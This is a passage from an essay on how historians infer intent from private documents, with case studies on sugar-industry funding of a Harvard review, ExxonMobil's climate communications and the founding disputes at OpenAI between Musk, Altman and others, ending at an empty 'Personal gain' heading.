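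The people who worked on the case will have an advantage in writing its history, as Fisher and DeLamarter did. They know the documents and will probably publish first. It helps to know whom an author worked for and whether a chapter began as an expert report.

Future historians of AI will probably have fewer frank memos like Gates's, but those that remain could be saved the way the ENIAC records were. A protective order usually restricts what a party may do with its opponent's documents but leaves it free to give away its own. Sperry Rand and Honeywell both gave theirs away within about a decade of the ruling, when ENIAC had long been obsolete. OpenAI could do the same with its files from 2017 and attach conditions. Sperry Rand's set at Hagley was closed for 25 years after Larson's ruling. If OpenAI closed its files for 25 years after the verdict, researchers could read them in 2051.

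## Inferring intentions from private words

Even if a company's files survive complete and anyone can read them, a historian still has to infer from a sentence what its writer intended, and perhaps from there what the company intended.

### Four things "intention" can mean

The research manager who wanted to skip the evals wrote, "I say we ship." She was annoyed about the delay that day, so her words show at least a passing wish. If she had also drawn up a release schedule that left no time for the evals, the two documents together would show a considered plan. If the board had then adopted her schedule, skipping the evals would have been the lab's policy, whatever she felt about it by then.

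If a lab's chief executive promised investors that he would never launch an untested model, the historian has to find out what he said, what the investors could fairly take it to mean, and whether he meant it at the time. Breaking the promise two years later does not show that he was lying, because he may have changed his mind.

Wishes, plans and policies each need their own evidence. An irritable email is good evidence of what its writer wished for, but poor evidence of a plan. Board minutes are good evidence of policy, but they reveal little about what any one director wanted, since directors often vote for things they dislike. Much of the argument over Brockman's notes is about whether he was recording a wish, a plan or a promise he did not mean to keep.

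### Witnesses in spite of themselves

In *The Historian's Craft*, published in 1949, the French medievalist Marc Bloch distinguished evidence that people meant for posterity from evidence they left without meaning to. Herodotus said he wrote his history so that people would not forget what others had done. Ancient Egyptians who put a guide to the afterlife in a tomb meant it only for the dead person. Bloch called people who leave the second kind of evidence "witnesses in spite of themselves," and thought historians were right to rely on them more and more, because they had not arranged their evidence for a historian's benefit.

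In Marc Bloch's terms, memoirs, company blog posts and courtroom testimony are intentional evidence, like Herodotus's Histories, while most emails are unintentional evidence, like the guides to the afterlife placed in Egyptian tombs. But Bloch warned that unintentional evidence can also be false. Ambassadors lie in their dispatches and merchants lie in their letters, and although they mean to deceive the recipient rather than later historians, a historian who forgets about the recipient can be deceived too.

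Private words are not always sincere. A founder also uses email to recruit, flatter and bargain. She might tell a researcher who worries about AI risk that safety is the reason the company exists, and tell an investor the same afternoon that speed will win the market. A week later, she might threaten to resign to get a larger share. Nobody outside would see these messages, yet she wrote each one to get something. They are better evidence of what she thought would persuade her readers than of what she believed. That can still be useful, because if she made the safety argument to every recruit, recruits probably cared about safety.

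Bloch's two kinds also overlap more than they did, now that many executives write emails with a court in mind.

### Questions to ask of a document

Source criticism is historians' term for the routine examination of where a document came from and what purpose it served. Six questions cover most of what historians need to ask when inferring intentions.

What a private document shows about intentions depends partly on who wrote it, because a writer's job limits what they could know. A 1969 marketing proposal at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson contained the line "Doubt is our product." The line is excellent evidence of how the company's marketing staff wanted to answer the case against smoking, but weak evidence of what its chemists believed.

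The meaning of a document can depend on whom it was written for. In 1973 two Ford employees compared the cost of a safety improvement, $11 a vehicle, with the value of the deaths and injuries it would prevent, counting each death as $200,000. The magazine *Mother Jones* published the figures in 1977 in an article accusing Ford of leaving a dangerous fuel tank in its Pinto car to save money. In 1991 the law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out that Ford had prepared the analysis for the federal car safety regulator, that it covered fuel leaks in rollovers of all cars and light trucks, and that the value per death came from the regulator. The document shows how Ford argued against a proposed rule, but not how its engineers had chosen the Pinto's fuel tank.

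The date of a private document matters because people change their minds. Someone who had only Bill Gates's "Internet Tidal Wave" memo of May 1995 might think he had long planned to take Microsoft onto the internet, but a year earlier he had doubted there was much money in it.

A historian also has to ask whether the writer had the authority to decide anything. In a paper leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source AI. This was one engineer's opinion, though many readers took it as Google's view, and Google continued to keep its best models closed.

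Words that could get the writer in trouble deserve more trust than words that please the reader. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned his vice president that a failure of the joint seals could kill people, and complained that the team working on the problem was not getting enough support. Six months later the seals failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart. Boisjoly had little to gain by annoying his managers, so he very probably meant what he wrote. But an employee may also send a warning like this to protect himself.

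Private words are stronger evidence of intention when action followed. Kevin Scott's 2019 email about Google's lead in AI is evidence of Microsoft's strategy because Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI the next month. Without that investment, the email would show only that Scott was worried.

Evidence about a writer's intentions can conflict even within one document. Junior staff often write frankly but don't make the decisions, while the bosses who do make them write carefully. If the historian is asking about policy, the writer's authority and the actions that followed matter most. If the question is what the writer sincerely believed, it matters more whom she was writing to and what she risked by writing.

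### How much a sentence should count

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the weight of a piece of evidence:

likelihood ratio = (chance of seeing these words if the person had the intention) ÷ (chance of seeing them if the person did not)

If the ratio is 1, the words are equally likely whether or not the accusation is true, so they are not evidence for or against it. The further the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the words support the accusation, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A historian multiplies the odds she would have given the accusation before reading the words by the ratio to get her new odds.

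The numbers in this example are illustrative. A historian wants to know whether a lab's chief executive planned to launch a model before his staff had finished testing it. Before reading his messages, she puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then she finds that he told the head of sales, "We'll cut whatever testing we have to." Perhaps 60% of executives with such a plan would write something like that during a launch. Perhaps 20% of executives without one would write it too, to calm a colleague who had promised customers a date. The message is therefore three times as likely if he had the plan, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%. The historian should still think it slightly more likely than not that he had no such plan, even though the quotation sounds damning.

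Next she finds an order, signed by him, canceling the computer time that the testers had booked. Perhaps 30% of executives with the plan would leave an order like that, compared with 1% of those without it, who might have moved the tests elsewhere. That ratio of 30 raises the odds to 90 to 4, or a chance of about 96%. The order is much drier than the message to sales, but it is ten times as strong as evidence.

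Readers usually ask how well a quotation fits the accusation, which is only the top half of the fraction. The bottom half is harder to estimate because it requires thinking of innocent reasons for writing the same words and judging how common they are. It also grows when a lawyer has searched a huge file for the worst line, as the earlier arithmetic on selection showed. The historian then has to estimate how likely the file is to contain any line that bad. If that probability is 95% for executives with the plan and 80% for those without, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and her 20% estimate rises only to about 23%.

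Multiplying ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If an executive sends the same angry sentence to three colleagues in ten minutes, the three messages count as one piece of evidence.

Nobody can measure these percentages exactly, but historians can often improve on a guess by looking at comparable people who are not under suspicion, or by counting what a whole set of documents contains. In the two disputes below, scholars disagreed mostly about the denominator.

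### Sugar money and the Harvard review

*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), by Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz, the professor who had received the leaked tobacco papers, examines a scientific review that Harvard nutritionists published in 1967. It draws on letters and reports from university archives, partly from the papers of D. Mark Hegsted, one of the Harvard scientists, rather than on documents from a lawsuit. This means that no opposing lawyer had picked out the worst pages, but also that the sugar industry had not been forced to hand over the rest.

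In December 1964 John Hickson, an executive at the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, proposed paying for research on heart disease. "Then we can publish the data and refute our detractors," he wrote. The following year the foundation commissioned a review of the research. According to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, the foundation set the aim of protecting sugar's reputation and examined drafts. It also chose papers for the scientists to cover and paid them $6,500, about $49,000 in today's money according to The Verge's *Inside the fight over the sugar conspiracy*. Hickson told Hegsted, one of the scientists, that the result was "quite what we had in mind." The review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, blamed saturated fat for heart disease, played down sugar's role, and did not mention the foundation's money.

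Hickson's intention is about as clear as private documents can make it, because he had the authority to propose the project, he wrote to colleagues who shared his aim, and the foundation acted on his proposal. Hegsted's intention is much harder to establish. He told Hickson he was well aware of the foundation's interest in carbohydrates, but a scientist might write that to any sponsor. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that the industry wrote or changed the manuscript.

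David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer challenged the claim that the sugar industry had shifted blame to fat in *Science* in February 2018. *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, summarizes their argument. Hegsted's group had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, that dismayed its funder by finding that saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The sugar industry learned of the results afterward and paid the scientists to review the literature and elaborate on what they already thought. Food companies routinely funded research in the 1950s and 1960s, including work by scientists who suspected sugar, and journals did not require authors to disclose the funding. The American Heart Association had already endorsed eating less saturated fat.

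If the Harvard scientists would probably have written much the same review without the money, its contents are weak evidence that the money influenced them. Johns and Oppenheimer support this point with Hegsted's record of displeasing his sponsors. They say he later lost a government job after his low-fat advice angered the beef industry. The Verge also reports that the *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977), which he largely edited, recommended eating 40% less sugar. This is limited evidence in his favor, because the reasons given were tooth decay and possibly diabetes, while the review was about heart disease.

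The Sugar Association, the foundation's successor, admitted in MPR News' *50 years ago, sugar industry quietly paid scientists* (2016) that the foundation should have been more open, but said that transparency standards were not then what they are today. The statement is self-serving but true, since the *New England Journal of Medicine* only began requiring authors to disclose conflicts of interest in 1984. The norm of the time makes a particular scientist's decision to take the money less revealing about him, but it doesn't clear the foundation, because a whole industry can follow a practice that biases research.

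In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, a letter to *Science* that May, Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz (2018) replied that their case did not depend on Hegsted's beliefs. They argued that the review had judged studies that implicated sugar more harshly than studies that implicated fat, and that scientists in the 1960s were already supposed to apply objective criteria. They denied having concluded that the review changed the course of policy. They also pointed to a second paper, from 2017, in which they reported that the foundation stopped funding an animal study, and did not publish its preliminary data, when the results suggested that sugar raised triglycerides, blood fats linked to heart disease.

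The double standard is useful evidence because anyone can check it in the published review without guessing at motives. But a scientist who sincerely believed that fat was to blame would probably have applied it too, as Johns and Oppenheimer said in a response printed beneath the letter from Kearns and colleagues. Reviews of that period commonly mixed published findings with the reviewer's opinion, and nobody had shown that this one would have been different without the sugar money. A draft from before Hickson's comments would help, if one turned up, as would a comparison with reviews by nutritionists who held the same views but took no sugar industry money.

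The dropped animal study is stronger evidence about the foundation, because dropping it was something the foundation did. But grants end for ordinary reasons too, and it would help to know how often the foundation dropped studies whose results it liked.

Kearns and her co-authors had a weaker case on whether they had claimed a large effect. Their paper was cautious, but Glantz had told the *New York Times* that the industry was "able to derail the discussion about sugar for decades." Johns and Oppenheimer replied that authors are responsible for what they tell journalists as well as what they publish. That seems right, especially since far more people read the newspaper than the journal.

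Later work partly supports each side. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that the industry had quietly funded Ancel Keys, the best-known advocate of the theory that fat causes heart disease, and, since 1944, Fredrick Stare, the head of the Harvard nutrition department and a co-author of the review. This supports the view that such funding was normal. But it also means that Harvard had been connected to the sugar industry for some twenty years when the review began, so the claim that the scientists reached their view before the sugar money arrived fits Hegsted better than Stare. Some of Stare's early funding was for research on tooth decay, so it does not show that anyone had bought his opinion about heart disease.

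One lesson of this dispute is that evidence of a payer's intention, however damning, does not establish the intention of the person he pays. Showing that money changed what a scientist wrote requires evidence of what he thought before he was paid. Letters between a sponsor and an author can also hardly show whether the review changed American diets. Kearns told The Verge that her group's focus was not on people's "(unobservable) motivations" but on the impact of the industry's research program. That is a defensible choice of subject, but the letters they found are better evidence of motive than of impact.

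### ExxonMobil and the 187 documents

In 2015 reporters published internal memos from the oil company Exxon about climate change. ExxonMobil, formed by Exxon's 1999 merger with Mobil, accused the reporters of cherry-picking, put a set of documents online and invited the public to read them all. Supran and Oreskes (2017) accepted the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They classified every document in a defined set of 187 instead of quoting the most striking memos.

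The set combined the internal documents that reporters and others had published, the papers and memos that ExxonMobil had offered in its defense, and the company's climate "advertorials" in the *New York Times*, which were paid advertisements written like editorials. The researchers recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans, expressed doubt, did both, or took no position. One researcher classified all the documents. As a check, both independently classified a random 36, and they agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

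| Kind of document | Number | Taking a position | Acknowledging human-caused climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had published its climate research in journals with few readers while spreading doubt in a newspaper that millions read. They rejected some critics' claim that it had suppressed the research. In 2000 one advertorial used a chart of sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea to suggest that current warming might be natural. The scientist who had produced the data called this "very misleading."

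The 80% for internal documents depends heavily on the researchers' decision to disregard doubts about whether warming was happening in documents up to 1990, and doubts about whether humans were causing it in documents up to 1995. Those were the years when the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion, and earlier doubts could be reasonable. For example, a 1982 Exxon briefing estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1 degrees Celsius, but also reasonably stated that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet.

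Without this allowance, only 3 of the 18 internal documents acknowledge human-caused warming without also doubting it, 11 both acknowledge and doubt it, and 4 only doubt it. Still, 14 of the 18 acknowledge it at least partly, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials. The company's private discussion had two sides, while its public advertisements mostly gave one. This is less dramatic than the claim that the company knew and lied, but the documents support it much better. The paper also explains its method openly enough for a reader to work this out, which is hard to do from a few quotations in a brief.

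A defined set of documents can still be biased. Journalists and ExxonMobil each chose which internal documents to publish, and nobody outside the company has seen the full files. Only four of the 20 internal documents that take a position date from 1989 to 2004, when the advertorials ran, so the comparison is mostly between memos from around 1980 and advertisements from the 1990s. The peer-reviewed papers allow a closer comparison, because company scientists were publishing them in the same years as the advertorials.

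### The company's criticism and the answer

In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, Oreskes and Supran (2017) write that ExxonMobil first responded by arguing that a few sentences in two of the advertorials undercut the whole analysis. They answered that both advertorials were already among the 187 documents. One advantage of counting documents is that a critic who finds one that points the other way has to show that the researchers left it out or misclassified it.

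In 2020 the same journal printed a comment by Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reported his main criticisms, which were that the study had blamed Exxon for Mobil's advertisements and had relied on advertisements that the environmental group Greenpeace had cherry-picked. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) quote him as saying that they had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials. They replied that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so a small share was to be expected.

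Supran and Oreskes also enlarged the set, which was a better answer. For an addendum published the same month, they searched the newspaper's archive and collected 1,448 advertisements. Eight assistants removed the irrelevant ones, and the two researchers classified the remaining 267. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 of 39 (72%) expressed only doubt, compared with 81% in the Greenpeace collection. Over the whole period from 1972 to 2009, 31 of 61 (51%) did. The Greenpeace collection had therefore made the company look somewhat worse, but the pattern for the main period held. From 2005, nearly all the advertorials that acknowledged human-caused warming did so only by implication, for example by describing how the company was saving energy.

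ExxonMobil also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on content analysis, the study's method of classifying texts. According to Legal Newsline, she objected that the investigators and a graduate student who worked with them had classified the documents, and that they knew what they were reading and had campaigned on the subject. In InsideSources she adds that content analysis cannot establish a statement's effect on the public, so it cannot show that anyone was misled.

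Both objections have some force. Two people who share a view of ExxonMobil can agree with each other 89% of the time and both lean the same way. Strangers could have classified the texts with the names and formats removed. On the second objection, the researchers had other evidence, including a published experiment in which reading an ExxonMobil advertorial affected how important people thought an issue was. But it is safer to call the advertorials misleading than to say they misled the public.

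In their reply, Supran and Oreskes wrote mainly about Neuendorf's ties to ExxonMobil. The company had paid her, wanted her report for its defense in climate lawsuits, and had described it as a refutation although no journal had reviewed it. Swarup had mentioned that the company requested the review but not that it paid for it. Supran and Oreskes were right to tell readers this. It explains why the company wanted the review, but it does not show that she was wrong about the classification, just as sugar industry funding does not show that Hegsted was wrong about fat. Their own study was funded by the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they declared. A more useful defense is that they published the quotations behind their classification of every document, so anyone who distrusts them can redo the work.

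Historians can take mostly practical lessons from this dispute. They can define the set of documents before reading for the argument, publish their rules, and show how relaxing those rules changes the result. This answers the charge of selective quotation, but a count of positions cannot by itself show what anyone meant to do. As evidence of intent, Supran and Oreskes relied on a few planning documents, especially an Exxon communications plan from 1988 and 1989 that aimed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

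### Whether a company can mean something

Swarup's point about Exxon and Mobil also applies to that plan. The 2017 paper mentions the plan directly before stating that "they" ran their first climate advertorial in 1989. But the plan was Exxon's, and until the merger the advertorials in the study were Mobil's. Mobil's advertorial cannot have carried out Exxon's plan unless the two companies were coordinating their publicity.

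Supran and Oreskes replied that ExxonMobil inherited legal and moral responsibility for both companies. But that does not mean Mobil's advertising staff knew what Exxon's scientists knew. Mobil's own files support a stronger reply. A 1983 Mobil report described the possible effects of burning fossil fuels, including flooded coastal cities, while noting considerable uncertainty. In 1995 Mobil helped an industry group write a primer that rejected arguments against the usual explanation of warming. Two years later Mobil told readers in an advertorial that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play."

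Those documents come from one company and are close in time, so they are much better evidence than a comparison across two companies, but they do not show that whoever approved the 1997 advertorial had read the 1995 primer. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company has an intention of its own when its official procedures produce a decision, whatever its employees privately wanted. On that view, a historian should look for evidence of approval, such as a committee's minutes, a signed budget, or a plan that the advertising department then followed.

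In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a federal appeals court held that proving a company committed securities fraud requires looking at the state of mind of the officials who made, approved or helped prepare the statement at issue, rather than the combined knowledge of all its employees.

Employees of an AI lab can contradict each other without anyone lying. Safety staff may write worried messages while marketing staff, who haven't seen them, write confident announcements. To show that the lab misled people on purpose, a historian needs to find someone who had read the messages and approved the announcements anyway.

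## What the record supports about OpenAI's founding and its turn to profit

Most accounts of OpenAI's early years make some of these four claims: that fear of Google drove the founders, that they used their public mission to recruit people, that Musk and the other founders agreed on a for-profit company but fell out over control, and that some founders wanted to get rich. A claim counts here as well supported if documents by more than one person agree with evidence from outside the lawsuit and no rival reading explains them equally well. It is partly supported if only a weaker version meets that standard, and open if the evidence fits opposite conclusions.

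Two books from May 2025 offer the most useful comparison. For *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff, without the company's cooperation. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* drew on more than 250 interviews for *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, who cooperated. Hao and Hagey could both read the founders' emails that had come out in late 2024, so their books add little confirmation where they agree with those emails. Neither could have read Brockman's notes in the court file, which stayed sealed until January 2026, so the notes are a fair test of what their sources told them.

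### Fear of Google and DeepMind

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC, the incubator he ran. A month later he sent a plan for a lab that would build the first general AI, and Musk answered, "Agree on all."

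Musk sounds more anxious in the early 2016 messages reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On February 19 he guessed that within two or three years DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would pass 10%. Three days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." He probably meant it, since he was approving higher salaries at the time and did not need to justify them to an employee. But OpenAI already existed, so these messages alone cannot show why he had backed it.

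Altman may have picked the argument most likely to persuade Musk. Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk came out less than a week before the May email, and in it Musk worries that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, could "produce something evil by accident." Hao argues that Altman echoed Musk's language to win him over. The email fits her view, since it mentions Google once and gives no reason for objecting to it. But Altman had written on his blog that February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, which is evidence that he worried about AI, though not about Google in particular.

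Hao's reading casts doubt on Altman's sincerity but not on Musk's fear of Google, because a pitch about Google would make little sense for someone who wasn't worried about it. Vance's book strongly corroborates that fear, since Musk voiced it before OpenAI existed and so could not have been trying to defend the lab.

The evidence is thinner for the other founders. In her January 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the founders concluded "after months of discussion" that someone other than Google should develop the technology, but the words she quotes come from Altman's opening email, which he sent only to Musk. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in September 2017 that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could create an "AGI dictatorship," but they were trying to persuade him of something at the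 time.

The record supports the claim well for Musk and for the way Altman presented the project to him, but only partly for the founders as a group.

### The mission as a recruiting tool

On December 8, 2015, three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that everyone would read the announcement's opening summary and the press would mostly quote it. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote, adding that he was not sure Brockman understood this. In his own draft, he described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns," acknowledged that the pay was low, and ended with the hope that the goal and the structure would matter most to "the best in the field." Altman kept that ending in his revision an hour later, so the two were offering recruits the nonprofit form partly in place of money.

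Musk's phrase "the whole point" was an exaggeration, since on November 22 he had wanted the announcement to appeal more to the general public, with a longer version for recruits behind a link. He was also unfair to Brockman, who had written that same day that the messaging mostly needed to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. In one sentence, Brockman combined an ideal with a strategy, saying that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group working for humanity and that this was the best way to become a leading research institution.

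But a sincere mission also attracts people, and the founders used similar language before they had an announcement to write. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world." In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted employment contracts to mention the rule. The certificate of incorporation OpenAI filed with Delaware that December states that the company is not organized for anyone's private gain. Founders who wanted only a slogan would have had less reason to propose rules that restricted them.

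An April 2016 email from Musk is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because he was almost certainly drafting a comment for publication. He wrote that control of AI should be widely distributed, and ended with "That is why we created OpenAI." Gonzalez Rogers weighed it, among other emails, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The full thread shows that a *New York Times* employee had asked, on behalf of the columnist Maureen Dowd, for Musk's reaction to remarks by Mark Zuckerberg.

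The star researchers who accepted OpenAI's pitch were paid very well for a nonprofit, but they still seem to have taken a large pay cut. According to Brockman's pay summary of February 2016, OpenAI had first offered its founding team $175,000 each, while Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers. Musk told Brockman to go higher still. In April 2018, Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times*, from OpenAI's 2016 tax return, that Sutskever had earned more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Ian Goodfellow, who joined that March, more than $800,000. Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers several times larger.

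The claim is well supported as long as it keeps the word "partly." Altman had written on his blog in 2013 that the most successful founders are "on a mission to create something closer to a religion." He knew a mission could help a company succeed, but he could also have believed in one.

Under its original certificate of incorporation, OpenAI would seek to "open source" its technology for the public benefit "when applicable." The amended certificate of April 2020, which OpenAI cites in its motion for summary judgment, replaced "open source" with "distribute." The amendment dropped the specific commitment that had appealed to researchers, although the original wording had already left the founders room to withhold technology.

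### The $1 billion pledge

On November 22, 2015, Musk told the others that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending." He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." In the announcement, OpenAI said that its donors had committed $1 billion, but that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

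OpenAI, citing its tax filings, says it received about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020, or 13% of the pledge. The court put Musk's share at about $38 million. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complains that he has supplied 70% of the cash. The $38 million and 70% figures could both be right, since Musk gave his cash early and others kept giving after he left.

In March 2023, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI. OpenAI's post of March 2024 put the sum below $45 million, and Bloomberg reported that Musk testified to roughly $38 million. The Bloomberg article compares his $38 million with the full $1 billion, but in the email he promised only to make up whatever other donors did not give.

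Brockman, like Musk, left a pledge unpaid. Jurors saw an email in which he asked Marissa Mayer, then the head of Yahoo, for money, listed well-known donors and wrote, "I'm personally donating $100,000." According to The Verge's *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026), he never gave that money, though the launch announcement had named him among the donors.

There is good evidence that Musk chose the $1 billion figure for its effect on outsiders, because he gave that reason in writing. It is unclear whether he meant to pay the shortfall. His remark "This is real" suggests that he expected others to rely on the pledge, and he had the means to pay. But he stopped his quarterly donations in 2017, and Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries. By that November, Brockman's notes on a talk with Zilis included the assumption that Musk was not going to "put personal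 money on the line." A record of someone asking Musk for the rest, and of his answer, would be better evidence of his intent than any of these remarks.

### A for-profit company and who would control it

The argument of 2017 began with the need for more computing power. On June 12 Sutskever told Musk that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete, because researchers had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of chips. A month later Sutskever asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, for up to $12 million plus running costs, and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. On August 11, after OpenAI's program beat leading players in one-on-one matches of the video game *Dota 2*, Musk wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

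The talks soon went badly. In late August Zilis passed on a list of questions from Brockman and Sutskever, beginning with whether Musk required absolute control. He replied that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start a company. They were still bargaining on September 4, when Zilis wrote to Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. According to The Mendocino Voice, it emerged at the trial that Brockman and Sutskever had themselves proposed giving Musk a bare majority and themselves 11% each. Nobody has published a document showing who first suggested a majority for Musk.

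Musk set out his ideas for the board on September 13. He would appoint four directors, the holders of common stock would elect three, and the board would grow to perhaps 12 or 16 members. OpenAI's December 2024 post quotes him as saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company." The quotation omits the rest of his sentence, "but this will change quickly," although the full email appears just below it. The post also describes his demands in stronger terms than OpenAI had used in March 2024. The earlier post said that he wanted "initial board control," while the December heading says "absolute control."

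Musk's email nevertheless gave the others grounds for concern. Nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. With four appointees, Musk could have blocked any new director, so he would have largely determined how fast his control faded.

On September 15, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The registration is the best evidence that Musk accepted a for-profit company, because it is an official filing and was not written to persuade anyone.

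On September 20, Sutskever objected in an email he signed for himself and Brockman, telling Musk that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Sutskever thought it was foolish to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator, since they all feared that Hassabis might become one.

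OpenAI's heading for this exchange is "We rejected Elon's terms," but the email is less definite. The senders write that they really want to work with Musk, hope to resolve their concerns, and ask all four founders to meet that day. Musk ended the talks, apparently within ten minutes, telling the others to go off on their own or continue as a nonprofit. He added that the earlier terms were "no longer on the table."

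OpenAI's timeline leaves out that Altman also wanted to be chief executive. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. They wrote that they did not understand why the title mattered so much to him and that his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals." That spring, newspapers had reported that he was considering a run for governor of California.

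In Hao's account, which is based on interviews, Brockman and Sutskever first leaned toward Musk as chief executive. Altman then persuaded Brockman that Musk would be too unpredictable, and Brockman persuaded Sutskever. Brockman's notes, which came out eight months after Hao's book, include the question of whether Musk was "the 'glorious leader' that I would pick." Brockman does not mention Altman's appeal in the notes, but they confirm that he was considering Musk for the job. thezvi quotes a magazine investigation, also based on interviews, that describes a "secret handshake deal" in which Altman would get the title and agree to resign under certain conditions. If that deal existed by September 20, it is odd that Brockman and Sutskever were still asking Altman why he wanted the title.

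Musk's side has a good reply to the claim that he accepted a for-profit. He agreed to one that he would control, and that company was never created. OpenAI built a different one, and Musk learned about it in pieces. Altman sent him a draft term sheet in August 2018 and an announcement in March 2019, and Musk asked only for a statement that he had no financial interest in it. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the profit cap, or that the nonprofit had moved nearly all its assets into the new entity. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its counterclaims that Musk had once advised a "similar reorganization," a description that leaves out important differences.

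Together, the emails, the registration and Hao's interviews are good evidence that both sides accepted a for-profit company in mid-2017 and broke off talks over control that September. The 2017 documents do not show whether Musk consented to the structure OpenAI adopted two years later.

### Tesla and Musk's departure

Control explains less about why Musk left in February 2018. On January 31 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google." He named two options, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and suggested perhaps doing both. For OpenAI he wanted a large increase in donations and a stronger board. He endorsed attaching OpenAI to Tesla the next day, when he forwarded the "cash cow" email. OpenAI's heading for the January 31 email combines the two messages by having him say that OpenAI would fail "unless we merged into Tesla."

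Brockman promised in his reply that night to try to remain a nonprofit. He also reported that possible backers had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments," so Musk had some warning that more money was likely to come from investors than from donors. According to OpenAI's January 2026 post, Musk had agreed earlier that month to raise $10 billion by selling a digital currency through a for-profit subsidiary. In his email, Musk wrote only that he had considered the idea and would not support it, which confirms the proposal but not his agreement.

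Accounts from outside the lawsuit conflict on why Musk left OpenAI. OpenAI announced in February 2018 that he was leaving the board to avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla. In March 2023, a year before Musk first sued, Reed Albergotti reported on the news site Semafor that Musk had told Altman OpenAI was fatally behind Google and had offered to run it himself. According to the report, the other founders refused, and Musk withdrew a large planned donation. Albergotti's sources were right about Google and control, but they combined the September 2017 fight over control with Musk's despair in January 2018 about competing with Google.

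At the trial, both Altman and Brockman stressed control. Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, reported Altman's testimony that it was Musk who had tried to take over. Lopatto (2026) reported Brockman's remark that Musk's engagement depended directly on how likely he thought OpenAI was to succeed. Brockman's remark fits the January email better. The record therefore only partly supports the idea that Musk left because the others denied him control. He stayed on the board for five months after that quarrel, and the documents from the end of his time there are mostly about money, management and Google.

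### Personal gain

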